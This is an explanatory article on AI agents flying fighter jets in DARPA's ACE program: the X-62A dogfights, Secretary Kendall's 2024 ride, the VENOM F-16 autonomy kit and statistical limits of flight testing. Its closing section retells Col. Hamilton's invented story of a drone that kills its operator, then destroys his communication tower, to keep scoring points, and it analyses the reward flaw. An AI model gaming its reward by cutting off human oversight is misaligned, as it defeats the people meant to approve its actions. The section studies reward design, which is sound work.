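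Zero takeovers is a narrower result than it may appear. A safety trip disconnects an agent without any action by the pilots, and the officials gave no count of trips. Shield AI writes of "near-zero safety violations" as a goal, which at least allows for a few. The sample is also small. Even if no pilot intervened on any of 21 flights, the true rate could have been as high as 13 percent per flight and still produced that record one time in twenty:

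$$(1 - 0.133)^{21} \approx 0.05.$$

The calculation treats the flights as repeated trials of the same software, although the software kept changing. It still shows why a clean record over 21 flights can support further testing but can't establish that an agent is reliable.

Officials did not disclose who won. Hefron cited national security and told reporters that the question did not capture the purpose of the tests. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He may have been referring to the September flights, to simulations or to both. Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024.

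Kendall's explanation for the wins is also open to some doubt. According to DefenseScoop, he said the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act, while an AI takes a microsecond. But Heron's agent won the 2020 contest while adjusting its controls only about ten times a second, and a real jet also takes time to respond to any command. An agent may still react sooner than a person in a dogfight, but only by a fraction of a second, far less than the difference Kendall described.

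### Why flight differs from simulation

A simulator's equations for how an aircraft moves are all approximations. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, for example, describes software on the X-62A that predicted the jet's motion using a model that treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind and assumed that the nose always points exactly where the jet is going. A dogfight simulator needs a more detailed model, but that model also leaves things out.

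Delay is one of the most important errors for an agent that has to aim. When a controller asks for more g, the control surfaces take time to move and the jet takes time to respond. The Guardrails model represents this as

$$\frac{dN_z}{dt} = \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau_z},$$

where $N_z$ is the actual load factor, $u_z$ is the one that the controller asks for, and $\tau_z$ sets how slowly the jet responds. The jet completes 63 percent of a requested change after $\tau_z$ seconds and 95 percent after three times as long.

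To use illustrative values, an agent might train on a simulated jet with a delay constant of 0.2 seconds, then fly a real one with a constant of 0.3. At 600 miles per hour, the agent commands an increase from 1 g to 5 g. After 0.2 seconds, the simulated jet is pulling 3.5 g and the real one 2.9 g. If the agent holds that command, the real jet's nose ends up about 0.8 degrees behind where the simulation would have put it. At a range of 2,000 feet, that moves the aim by about 29 feet, nearly the full wingspan of an F-16. The agent can detect and correct the error, but the correction goes through the same delay, and an agent trained on a faster-responding jet may correct too much and swing past the target.

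Flight data from the X-62A shows a small error of this kind. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports a test in which the software limited the pilot to 4 g. The software never commanded more than that, so according to the model the jet should have stayed within the limit. The measured load still exceeded it by a fraction of a g, because the command had to pass through the actuators first. The excess did no harm in that test, but such differences can build up over a whole fight, as tiny differences between processors did in Lockheed Martin's simulations.

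Sensors add another error, because a real jet's instruments measure its speed and attitude with some noise, while a simulator can supply exact values. On the X-62A, this mainly affected the agent's data about its own aircraft, since the agent did not have to find the opponent with a sensor.

Other differences showed up only when experienced pilots watched an agent fly. Shield AI reports that, on early flights, its agent closed in too aggressively when trying to take a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, which engineers built into the agent's training. The company says the agent was more precise and safer in the next tests, but published no figures. Lockheed Martin's designers had guarded against the same problem in their reward for closing speed.

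### Retraining between flights

After a flight, engineers and pilots discussed what the agent had done and whether a pilot could have predicted it. The engineers then changed the training or the surrounding software, tested the new version in simulation and loaded it for another flight. Shield AI calls this routine "fly-fix-fly". FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the teams retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight. Hatch says the fastest turnaround for an updated agent was 14 hours.

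Training one of Lockheed Martin's policies for the 2020 contest had taken up to a month, so an overnight update was probably an adjustment to an existing agent. Large amounts of computing helped, with Shield AI running millions of simulated dogfights a day. Its best agents faced increasingly capable opponents in a league.

Before flying, a new version had to pass tests in a detailed simulation and then on real aircraft hardware on the ground. The company expected an agent to win more than 90 percent of fights that it started with an advantage and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those that it started on the defensive. It also scored how smoothly the agent moved the controls. The company does not report how the agents scored in the air, so these requirements for flight are the closest thing to a published performance record for ACE's later agents.

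Crews could change agents even faster than engineers could retrain them. Valpiani told Defense One that crews uploaded software while the jet was waiting to take off and switched between versions of the same agent in the air. This let a crew compare two versions minutes apart, in the same weather and against the same opponent.

The program as a whole moved much more slowly than these turnarounds suggest. Search describes millions of dollars' worth of flight time and months of planning among dozens of organizations. The teams were limited to a fixed set of observations, actions and tasks. To stay on schedule, they often chose not to try new algorithms.

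### Perfect information about the opponent

The X-62A flights had a major limit. In July 2026 Valpiani, by then DARPA's manager for AIR, told Aerospace America that the agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and engaged with simulations, not live sensors. In September 2023 they fought a real, piloted F-16, but they did not have to find it by radar or estimate its speed from a poor track.

Search had described the same arrangement a year earlier. The adversary transmitted the data the agent needed, including its own position, which an opponent in a war would not do. The agent received fewer than 100 values, whereas a fighter's sensors can produce megabits of data every second. Readings from those sensors can also be wrong. A radar may give an ambiguous range or speed, an infrared camera may lose a target that does not stand out against the sky, and a warning receiver may report a threat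 that isn't there.

The agents had the same advantage against Banger in 2020, so the 2023 flights did not resolve that objection to the simulated match. Even if a victory had been disclosed, it would have been unclear how much of it was due to the agent's better information.

Valpiani's description fits the flights up to 2023 but not everything the X-62A has done since. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that an agent on the jet used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft in April 2026. Lockheed Martin (2026) counts 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights with its infrared sensor. An intercept is simpler than a dogfight, though, because the agent does not have to outmaneuver an opponent that is fighting back. In a separate project in 2025, agents trained in simplified, randomized simulations practiced missile evasion on the X-62A.

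The 2022 and 2023 flights showed that an agent trained in simulation could control a full-size fighter despite the delays and errors of a real aircraft, which had been uncertain. ACE's agents did this while flying close to a human opponent whose moves no simulator had generated, and no safety pilot had to take over. The flights also gave the Air Force a working method for testing software that nobody could verify in advance. Gray considered this the real purpose of the program and said dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that the school could start testing autonomous AI in the air.

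The method depended on the X-62A, and the Air Force owns only one. Its safety trips came from decades of work as a simulator, and its handling, computers and cockpit differ from those of the F-16s in service. In 2023 it also lacked the working combat sensors an agent would need to find an opponent on its own.

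## The Air Force secretary's ride in an AI-flown jet, 2024

The X-62A made its best-known flight on May 2, 2024, at Edwards Air Force Base, carrying Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force and its civilian head. He sat in the front seat for about an hour while AI agents flew the jet on and off against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The secretary rode in the experimental jet, not a VENOM F-16. The first three F-16s for VENOM had only just reached Eglin for modification, and the modified jets did not fly until June 2026, as King reports.

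### The announcement and the weeks before the flight

Kendall announced the ride on April 9, 2024, at a Senate hearing on the Air Force's 2025 budget. "There will be a pilot with ..." he told the Appropriations Committee's defense panel, adding that he hoped neither he nor the pilot would have to fly the airplane. Copp (2024), in *AI-operated fighter jet will fly Air Force secretary on test run*, connected the ride to the Air Force's plan for a fleet of more than 1,000 autonomous drones.

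Later in April, DARPA and the Air Force disclosed the September 2023 dogfights, and DARPA hinted at the secretary's coming flight, according to FlightGlobal. On April 24, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to develop prototypes of its uncrewed combat aircraft. The secretary flew eight days later, and whether or not anyone planned the timing, his flight gave the Air Force vivid publicity for a large purchase.

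The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch the flight on the condition that they report nothing until it was over. AP's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* says that Kendall went to Edwards to see the AI fly and to "make a public statement of confidence" in it. This flight is better documented than the dogfights of September 2023 because outside witnesses saw it.

### What happened in the air

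The safety pilot sat behind Kendall, who was 75. Neither jet fired live weapons.

The X-62A flew at more than 550 miles per hour and pulled up to 5 g, AP reported. UPI (2024) called this a "relatively low-speed" demonstration because the jet stayed below the speed of sound, but dogfights usually do, since hard turns cost speed. The g-force tells more about how demanding the fight was. In a level turn, a jet's nose swings at the rate

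$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{v},$$

where $n$ is the load in g's, $v$ the speed and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 550 miles per hour and 5 g, that is about 11 degrees per second. The jet would need 32 seconds to complete a circle some 8,300 feet across. At 9 g, the most an F-16 pilot normally pulls, it would turn at about 20 degrees per second. So the maneuvers were hard on a passenger but well short of what an F-16 can do.

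The two jets came within 1,000 feet of each other, according to AP. That is half the distance officials had given for September 2023 and equal to Shield AI's minimum separation. If both 1,000-foot figures are exact, the agents flew at that minimum with the secretary on board, but AP's figure may be rounded.

The AI flew for only part of the hour. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), Kendall describes "about 10 or a dozen different situations", each of which he started by pressing a button on his control stick. Even if these runs had filled the entire flight, each would have averaged only five or six minutes. Takeoff, landing and the return to a starting position before each run also took time, so the AI probably had control for no more than a few minutes at a stretch, which is still long enough for several full circles.

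The Air Force published two versions of the same press release, both by Hatch and Kozaitis, that differ on how long Kendall and the safety pilot left the controls untouched. *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* says "throughout several test runs", while *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* says "throughout the entire test flight". News outlets repeated the broader claim, and Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force’s top leader in a dogfight* describes a jet "flown entirely by an AI-powered brain".

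The narrower version is more believable because Kendall had to use the stick at least to press the button, and the agent had no training for the rest of the flight. Brett Darcey, an executive at Shield AI, which made the agent, said it "wasn't even built to fly from point A to point B, necessarily" (Easley, 2024, *Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall*). The safety pilot most likely took off, set up each engagement and landed, much as the test pilot did two years later on the first VENOM flight with an agent.

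### How Kendall judged the AI

Kendall discussed the flight six days later at a conference on AI and national security in Washington. He said the AI had "roughly an even fight" with a "very good" pilot who had two or three thousand hours of experience. He thought it would have beaten a less experienced pilot. Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* reports that at one point the two jets chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile.

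The three versions of the software he had seen all persuaded him that the Air Force was "on the right path", but he said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

This is more modest than Kendall's remark in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely". AP wrote in May 2024 that some versions of the AI on the X-62A were already beating human pilots, but gave no number of fights. Aerospace America reported that month that officials were still keeping the results secret. "Roughly an even fight" is therefore one of the few public statements about how an agent did against a person in a real aircraft.

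It is a weak measurement, though. Kendall gave no score, and a score from so few runs would have been imprecise. If the agents had won exactly five of ten, a true win rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 percent would be consistent with that result at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The runs were also split among three versions of the software, so there is even less evidence about any one of them.

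The agents still had perfect information about the opponent, while the human pilot had to keep the other jet in sight. A limit on g-forces, however, could have given the human pilot an advantage. If the X-62A limited its maneuvers to protect its 75-year-old passenger while the F-16 did not, an even fight would be to the agents' credit. If both jets kept to the same limit, the comparison is fairer but applies only to gentler flying than the jets are capable of. The Air Force's releases do not give the rules of the engagement.

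Kendall's remark about less experienced pilots was a guess, because no such pilot flew against the agents that day. It is plausible, since Easley reports that the agent on Kendall's flight was a direct descendant of the one that beat Banger in 2020. But a less experienced pilot might lose for a different reason than an expert would, such as mishandling speed in a long turn, and only actual fights would show how often that happens.

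Kendall's background makes him a better judge of the engineering than of the tactics. He had been an Army officer, not a fighter pilot. He describes himself as an aerospace engineer at heart, and in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall* he says he was chief engineer at Raytheon, the missile maker. He was also an advocate for the technology. "It's a security risk not to have it," he told AP after landing, and he had already committed the Air Force to buying uncrewed jets that would depend on this kind of software.

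### What a demonstration ride can show

Other officials had praised the program from their offices, but Kendall's public ride was a signal of confidence that is hard to fake, because he shared the danger if the technology failed. An accident would have killed or injured the head of the service and probably set back the whole effort. He and the people who approved the flight evidently thought an accident was very unlikely.

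However, their confidence may not have rested on the agent, because the automatic safety trips and the safety pilot could have kept Kendall safe even with a rather poor agent in control. The ride does show that the Air Force accepted these safeguards for a senior passenger, which is a stricter test than accepting them for test pilots, who take on such risks as part of their job.

The trips protect less well against collisions. With another jet within 1,000 feet, Kendall depended on the agents to follow their separation rules, on the safety pilot to react quickly and on the opposing pilot's skill. The approval of such close passes is therefore better evidence that the testers trusted the software, presumably because of the earlier flights.

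The secretary's flight adds little evidence about how often the AI fails. Counting it as a 22nd success after ACE's 21 earlier flights lowers the upper limit on the true rate of takeovers only from 13.3 to 12.7 percent per flight. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a takeover, far more than ACE had. AP counted about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight in September 2023. These may be separate flights, or the figure may be an approximation of the official 21.

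The team chose the day, the agents, the starting positions and the opponent, so the flight was not a random sample. A sensible team would also avoid using its least reliable software to fly the secretary. Everyone expected a good result under those conditions, so it should change an observer's opinion only slightly, and much less than a failure would have.

The agent's task was also narrow. Darcey told Easley that it had to work out where the adversary was, what the adversary was doing and how to position the jet for "both safety and weapons effectiveness". It had no part in finding the opponent or deciding whether to fight. AP reported that Kendall had seen enough to trust such an AI with decisions about launching weapons. The flight did not test those decisions, because everyone on it knew which aircraft was the opponent and that the jet would not fire a weapon.

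Darcey said that Shield AI's flights as a whole had proved that reinforcement learning can fly an aircraft and that the company's approach is "scalable". The flights support the first claim, but the second is harder to accept on this evidence. To extend the agent to other missions, Shield AI had split it into modules that engineers can rearrange. Darcey suggested that five modules for a dogfight might grow into dozens for a mission that also included meeting a tanker and flying home. He admitted that the difficulties lie "at the seams" between modules, where the software switches tasks. Kendall's flight largely avoided such switches, because people started each run and probably flew the jet between runs.

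### The 2024 headline and the 2026 flights

The headline "AI-operated fighter jet will fly Air Force secretary on test run" dates from April 9, 2024, but it still circulates beside news of the VENOM flights and is easy to mistake for part of that news. It is in the future tense and includes neither the secretary's name nor the year. The article's photograph shows an F-16 at Eglin, where the VENOM jets now fly, although Kendall flew in California. Copp describes the aircraft as one of the F-16s that the Air Force had "converted for drone flight", which sounds more like the VENOM fleet than the one-of-a-kind X-62A.

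Two events that happened to fall on July 16, 2026, add to the confusion. DARPA announced the AI-controlled VENOM flight, and Kendall spoke at a discussion held by the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, an air power research group, where he argued that machines can sometimes outperform human operators. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) correctly calls him a former secretary, since he held the post from 2021 to 2025.

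His successor, Troy Meink, flew from Eglin on November 21, 2025, in the back seat of an F-15EX, a crewed fighter newer and larger than the F-16. His jet led a formation of four. The 53rd Wing (2025), which also takes part in VENOM testing, says the flight was meant to familiarize him with the F-15EX's tactics, weapons capacity, radars and sensors. The first modified VENOM jet did not fly until seven months later. As of early December 2026, no published report or announcement showed that Meink had flown in a VENOM jet or planned to.

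## How ordinary F-16s were modified, 2022 to 2026

The Air Force needed more flying time than the X-62A could provide, and it wanted to test agents with combat sensors and in groups.

ACE made 21 flights in ten months, about two a month, on a jet it had to share. At that pace, the roughly 3,000 flights needed to show a takeover rate below one in a thousand would take more than a century. Six jets, each flying twice a week, could complete them in about five years. Engineers would change the software many times in that period, so even six jets could not prove any one version that reliable, but they would expose faults much sooner than one shared jet.

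Sandboxx's *Project VENOM* reports that Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, then head of the Air Force Test Center, told a public forum in March 2023 that the X-62A was "great for the control development" but short of sensors. The F-16s chosen for VENOM have a radar that steers its beam electronically and warning systems that detect hostile radars. An agent that relies on such sensors has to handle late and uncertain information, which ACE's agents never faced. In April 2026, before any of the modified jets flew, the X-62A carried out infrared intercepts, which weakened the sensor argument for VENOM.

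AIR still needed several aircraft. Its new manager, Highland, described the "planned evolution" as a move from flying single aircraft to flying several jets together, according to Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. A two-against-two fight with an agent in every aircraft would use four of the six VENOM jets and leave two as spares.

The Air Force was already flying XQ-58 Valkyrie drones with AI software at Eglin, but a drone has to manage the whole flight without a pilot. In an F-16, Dertien explained, the pilot can fly to and from the test airspace, so developers can concentrate on what the software does there. According to budget documents quoted by Air Force Times (2023), having a person in the cockpit also reduces the risk.

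### Origin and budget

DARPA traces VENOM to ACE, while Sandboxx treats it as an outgrowth of Skyborg, the Air Force Research Laboratory's program for AI-driven uncrewed aircraft. Both are probably partly right. ACE's contractors designed the kit, and the Air Force supplied the jets, the test crews and a budget line. Dertien said VENOM would build on both Skyborg and the X-62A work.

In January 2023, Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, described VENOM in the service's *Airman Magazine* as a bridge between today's fully crewed aircraft and fully autonomous ones. The Air Force first requested money for the program that March, in the proposed budget for fiscal year 2024. It asked for nearly $50 million, with $47.4 million for research and development and $2.5 million for acquisition support. It expected to need another $17 million to $19 million a year for the next four years,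 or about $120 million over five years in total.

The first year's share is about 40 percent of the total, which is consistent with a program that must modify its aircraft before flying them. A year later, the Air Force requested just under $17 million for fiscal 2025, close to its plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16*. These figures are requests to Congress, so they do not show what the Air Force spent.

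Dividing $120 million by six does not give the price of converting an F-16, because the total covers more than the conversions and leaves out whatever ACE paid contractors to design and install the kit. AIR, which now uses the jets, has a separate line in DARPA's budget.

The same 2024 request included $69 million for an Experimental Operations Unit, which would work out how squadrons should use uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones. Planned spending on the unit through 2028 totaled more than $280 million, over twice as much as for VENOM. The Air Force evidently expected developing tactics and training to be at least as much work as testing the software in F-16s.

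VENOM was also supposed to save money on other aircraft. Brig. Gen. Dale White, who then managed the Air Force's fighter programs, wanted to develop one core set of autonomy software and keep improving it, so the service would not have to "recreate the wheel" for every new aircraft. VENOM keeps the agent separate from the kit, which fits that plan, but an agent trained to fly an F-16 would still need retraining for an aircraft that accelerates and turns differently.

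### The aircraft and the schedule

In March 2023 the Air Force had not formally chosen a base for VENOM, but it had already requested 118 staff positions at Eglin in its budget. The first three F-16s had arrived there by April 1, 2024, and the Air Force announced their arrival on April 3, Phelps reported in *F-16s Begin Autonomous Flight Trials For U.S. Air Force VENOM Program*. The sixth and last F-16 landed on April 1, 2025, when three of the others were being modified.

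The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) identifies all six as F-16Cs, the single-seat model. A VENOM pilot therefore has to watch the agent, the instruments and any nearby aircraft alone, work that two pilots could share on the X-62A.

In April 2024, an Eglin spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the project's managers "don't want to speculate" about when the jets would be ready. The Air Force later planned a first flight in 2025, according to Shephard's *USAF's F-16 to fly pilotless for first time in 2025*, although the word "pilotless" in the headline is wrong.

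In April 2025 the Air Force published a somewhat different target. King wrote in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that a fully modified jet would "possibly" be ready to begin testing within 18 months of the first arrivals, or by about October 2025. The modified jets first flew in June 2026, about 26 months after the first arrivals.

The program therefore looks eight months late, but the two dates may refer to different events. The plan called for ground tests of a complete jet before any flight, and King reported in July 2026 that those tests took months. A jet ready for ground testing in October 2025 would have met the target and could still have first flown the following June. That would not explain why the Air Force missed its plan to fly in 2025 by at least five months. Neither its July 2026 release nor DARPA's mentions a delay.

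### The parts of the VENOM Autonomy Kit

The Air Force has for years flown F-16s with nobody on board, using old jets converted into full-size aerial targets called QF-16s. The Aviationist contrasts these with the VENOM jets, which always carry a pilot. The VENOM jets also have working combat sensors, and their software is meant to choose tactics. Public descriptions of the VENOM kit cover what its main parts do but give little detail about how they work.

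DARPA describes a "novel interface" with the jet's flight controls and its mission systems, which normally include the radar, the warning receivers and the computers that manage weapons. The Aviationist reports that the jet's own flight control computer handles the control surfaces, so an agent's command is probably a request to that computer, as it was on the X-62A.

The connection to the mission systems is newer. Valpiani, then AIR's manager, said the team had automated "flight controls and sensors". DARPA has not published a list of the commands an agent can give, but if they include directing the radar, an agent can affect what data it has a few seconds later. It might keep the beam on one aircraft and miss another approaching from the side. ACE's agents did not have to make this choice because they were given perfect information.

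The F-16's flight control computer already moves the control surfaces electronically, but the pilot sets the engine's thrust with a lever. Engineers added an auto-throttle so that software could set the thrust. The X-62A did not need one because its simulation system could already command the engine.

Thrust matters in a fight because hard turns create drag, which slows the jet. In level flight, the speed $v$ changes at the rate

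$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g\,\frac{T-D}{W},$$

where $T$ is thrust, $D$ is drag, $W$ is the jet's weight and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. As an illustration, take a 25,000-pound jet in a turn that produces 20,000 pounds of drag. With 25,000 pounds of thrust, it gains about 4 miles per hour every second. With 10,000 pounds, it loses about 9. If the drag stays the same, the two settings produce speeds 66 miles per hour apart after only five seconds. An agent that is about to overshoot its opponent needs the lower setting, and one that is running out of speed in a long turn needs the higher one. Without the auto-throttle, the pilot would have to make those choices, and the test would no longer show what the agent could do by itself.

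The Air Force has not said whether the device moves the pilot's lever or signals the engine some other way. A moving lever would let the pilot feel what the agent was doing with the engine.

The jets also carry extra measuring equipment. If an agent turns the wrong way, the cause might be its training, a bad radar track or a command that the interface changed or delayed. To tell these apart, engineers need a record of the data the agent received, the commands it sent and how the jet responded. The recordings can also be used to study how pilots and machines work together. Maj. Gen. Heather Pringle, then commander of the Air Force Research Laboratory, expected the flights to produce a great deal of data on this, Air Force Times reported.

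The pilot's switch is one safeguard, but the design also has to protect the jet before the pilot can react. Coleman told *Airman Magazine* that the Air Force would fit the F-16s with an "autonomous safety box" into which engineers could load an agent. In April 2025, King said the planned safety standard would require that no command from an agent could make the jet exceed its limits.

It is unclear from these statements whether the limits are enforced in the kit, in the F-16's own flight control computer or in both, and what happens when an agent reaches one. The system might disconnect the agent, as the X-62A's safety trips do, or reduce the command to a safe level and let the agent continue. Reducing the command would spare the pilot a sudden handover, but the agent might keep making the same mistake.

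### Leaving the core software unchanged

Valpiani said the team had automated the F-16 "without changing the jet's core software". DARPA does not define "core software", but the term most likely means the programs an ordinary F-16 already uses to control its flight and manage its sensors and weapons. If so, those programs would handle an agent's command for a 6 g turn much as they handle a pull on the stick.

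The X-62A's engineers could keep changing flight-critical software because they had the safety trips as a backup. A standard F-16 has no such trips. Leaving its existing software unchanged keeps the aircraft under the control of code that engineers already trust after many years of service.

Leaving the F-16's core software unchanged also shortens approval. An error in flight control software can destroy an aircraft, and a change in one place can cause a fault in another, so engineers have to retest much more than the lines they changed. Coleman said that certifying software to fly usually takes so long that a program might manage one new version a year. If the core software stays the same, the evidence that it is safe remains largely valid. Engineers then have to show that the kit cannot pass on a dangerous command, after which they can replace the agent without repeating most of the work,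 as long as the kit and its limits do not change. Svan (2026) also connects the unchanged software to "a faster developmental pipeline."

Coleman said VENOM would allow "tens of thousands" of software deliveries a week, an extravagant estimate. Even 10,000 a week would give each of the six jets a new version about every six minutes, day and night. The figure could only make sense if nearly all of those versions ran in simulation, where the F-16's certification was never the obstacle. The X-62A is a fairer comparison. Engineers could update its agents overnight, and if VENOM can match that on six jets, it will still be far faster than one version a year.

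The approach probably has drawbacks too, though DARPA has not discussed any. An agent can do only what the existing software allows. For example, the F-16's flight control computer limits how hard the jet can maneuver, and an agent working through it cannot exceed that limit. This hardly matters while a pilot is on board, because the maneuvers have to stay within what the pilot's body can withstand.

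Limits on the information an agent receives could matter more. The F-16's designers wrote its mission software for a human pilot, who needs a clear display rather than every faint radar return. If the kit receives only the processed data, an agent cannot recover weak signals that the software has discarded. Each computer between the agent and the control surfaces may also add a small delay, which the training simulator would have to reproduce.

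DARPA presents the flights as proof that the United States can convert "standard operational fleet aircraft" to use AI. The six jets show that such a conversion is possible, but they are specially instrumented test aircraft. VENOM test pilot Tim Stevens said they were supported by "a dedicated team of hundreds", and the first jet took more than two years to get from arrival to flight. Later conversions would presumably be faster, but neither DARPA's release nor the Air Force's mentions a plan to fit the kit to other F-16s.

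### Who built the kit

DARPA says "multiple performers", its term for contractors, designed and integrated the kit, but does not name them. Lockheed Martin may be one of them. HigherGov, a website that compiles US government contract data, lists a DARPA contract with the company titled "Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Ta 4", worth up to about $27.8 million. The 22 in the contract's identifier indicates that DARPA awarded it in fiscal year 2022, so Lockheed Martin had joined the program by then, although DARPA had passed it over in 2020.

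Lockheed Martin could plausibly have helped build the VENOM kit. It makes the F-16, and it wrote the X-62A software that converts outside commands, which does much the same job as the VENOM interface. The contract's dates also fit. Its possible end moved from February 2025 to August 2027, while its maximum value rose by only 3 percent, which suggests that the work took longer than expected without growing much. But the contract record does not mention VENOM, and the money may have paid for work on the X-62A. Even if Lockheed Martin helped build the kit, DARPA's wording means that at least one other contractor was involved.

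## Simulation and safety checks before the first flight

VENOM's AI agents began flying simulated missions in 2024, about two years before one of the program's jets first flew. The first simulations pitted one aircraft against one. By April 2025, King reported, they had moved on to two against two and covered combat both within and beyond visual range. The program then tested the software with the aircraft's systems, ran hardware tests in an F-16 simulator, and spent months on ground tests. Each stage replaced something simulated with something real, so it could expose faults the previous stage had missed.

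### Repeating a fight 1,000 times

The simulations run faster than real time, though the Air Force has not said how much faster. At 100 times real speed, for example, a five-minute fight would take three seconds, and one computer could finish 1,000 fights in 50 minutes instead of about three and a half days.

Maj. Trent McMullen, who heads the advanced capabilities division of the 40th Flight Test Squadron, said that engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions vary and recommend changes for its developers to make. If the agent always responds to the same situation in the same way, its decisions will vary only if something else differs between runs, such as the starting positions, the opponent's choices or sensor errors.

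Moving to two against two adds new ways to fail. Two aircraft form only one pair that can collide, while four aircraft form six.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 varied runs of a scenario without a failure, such as a collision. By the same calculation as for the X-62A's 21 flights, an agent that failed in 0.3% of runs would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, since $(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$. Engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the agent fails less than once in about 330 runs of that scenario, but they learn much less about rarer failures.

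| True failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 runs | Clean runs needed to rule out that rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 |

A set of 1,000 simulated fights will almost certainly expose a common fault and give engineers several examples to study, but it will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 fights. Engineers have to restart the count each time they retrain the agent.

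By the same arithmetic, real vehicles need far more testing. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a set of slides on testing AI in aviation, estimates that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver. That is roughly three divided by the US road death rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Javorsek, the former manager of ACE, contrasted this distance with the "very few" flight hours available for air combat AI and proposed using whole squadrons of crewed aircraft to collect more.

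Testers can run 300,000 simulations, but the results support conclusions only about the simulated world. If an agent fails whenever its radar confuses two aircraft, and the simulated radar never makes that mistake, a million runs would not expose the fault. In his slides, Javorsek tells testers to "allow for, and even anticipate, simulation/reality mismatch".

Navigation is one possible source of such a mismatch. A jet that loses its GPS signal must rely on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the jet's measured motion. Search notes that this estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After half an hour, the estimated position could be off by about 2,400 feet, more than twice the minimum separation in the X-62A's dogfights. If two jets coordinate by sharing their positions, both positions may be wrong, and an agent trained with exact positions would have had no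 reason to learn to leave more room.

Search also argues against copying each sensor exactly, because a software update can change how the sensor performs. An agent trained on a range of plausible sensor errors should cope better with such changes than one trained on a single precise model, but it still needs to be tested with the real sensor.

### From software tests to a complete jet

In *software-in-the-loop* testing, engineers run the agent together with the software that will connect it to the aircraft, while a computer simulates the rest. VENOM used these tests to make sure that the agent connected to and communicated with the jet's systems. Such a test can catch an altitude sent in meters instead of feet, or a roll command with the wrong sign. These mistakes can ruin a flight even if the agent's tactics are excellent. The test cannot show whether the software will run at the right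 speed on the aircraft's own computers.

*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing adds real equipment, which receives simulated flight data and sends back real commands. Engineers can then measure delays and check that the agent still behaves as it did before. This is worth checking because Lockheed Martin's 2020 agent could win a fight on one processor and lose it on another.

The main goal of VENOM's hardware tests was safety. According to McMullen, engineers had to confirm that the agent's commands could not "break the aircraft or pilot". The jet had to stay inside its flight envelope whatever the agent commanded. Testers can check a limit like this by sending extreme commands, such as full stick in one direction and then the other, and seeing what reaches the controls, so they do not have to wait for a good agent to make a rare mistake.

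An F-16 simulator lacks a real engine, and its wiring may differ from the jet's. King reported in July 2026 that the ground tests covered the aircraft's engines and systems, the VENOM kit, the measuring equipment, maintenance checks and overall airworthiness. On the ground, engineers can find a loose connection, electrical interference or an auto-throttle that changes the engine's power setting too slowly. But no air flows over a parked jet's wings, so they cannot find out how the jet, flying at 500 miles per hour, will respond when its control surfaces move.

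### The drone that attacked its operator

Penalties in training did not fully stop an early version of Lockheed Martin's agent from flying too low. A story Air Force Col. Tucker Hamilton told in 2023 illustrates another weakness of penalties, although its events never happened.

Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin, part of the wing that now tests VENOM. In May 2023 he told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about an AI-controlled drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final decision on each attack and sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator to keep earning points. After its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

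In an invented example of the fault in the reward, the drone earns 10 points for each site, even without the operator's approval, and the operator approves seven attacks out of ten. The trainers later subtract 50 points for killing the operator. A better reward would give points only for approved attacks.

| What the drone does | Points for every site | Same, with penalty for killing the operator | Points for approved attacks only |
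|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator, then attacks | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower, then attacks | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The figures are averages per site. The penalty removes one way around the operator, but the drone still gains just as much by attacking the tower. The trainers could penalize that too, but they would have to anticipate every other route. If the drone earns points only for approved attacks, it gains nothing by silencing the operator. It might still gain by making a doubtful target look more convincing, so this reward would also need testing.

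The story also depends on odd design choices. Cutting off the operator would help the drone only if it could attack without receiving an answer. If it needed approval to fire, destroying the tower would leave it unable to attack. The training simulator would also have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could attack. An agent that learned to dogfight in a simulator containing only two aircraft could not have discovered either tactic.

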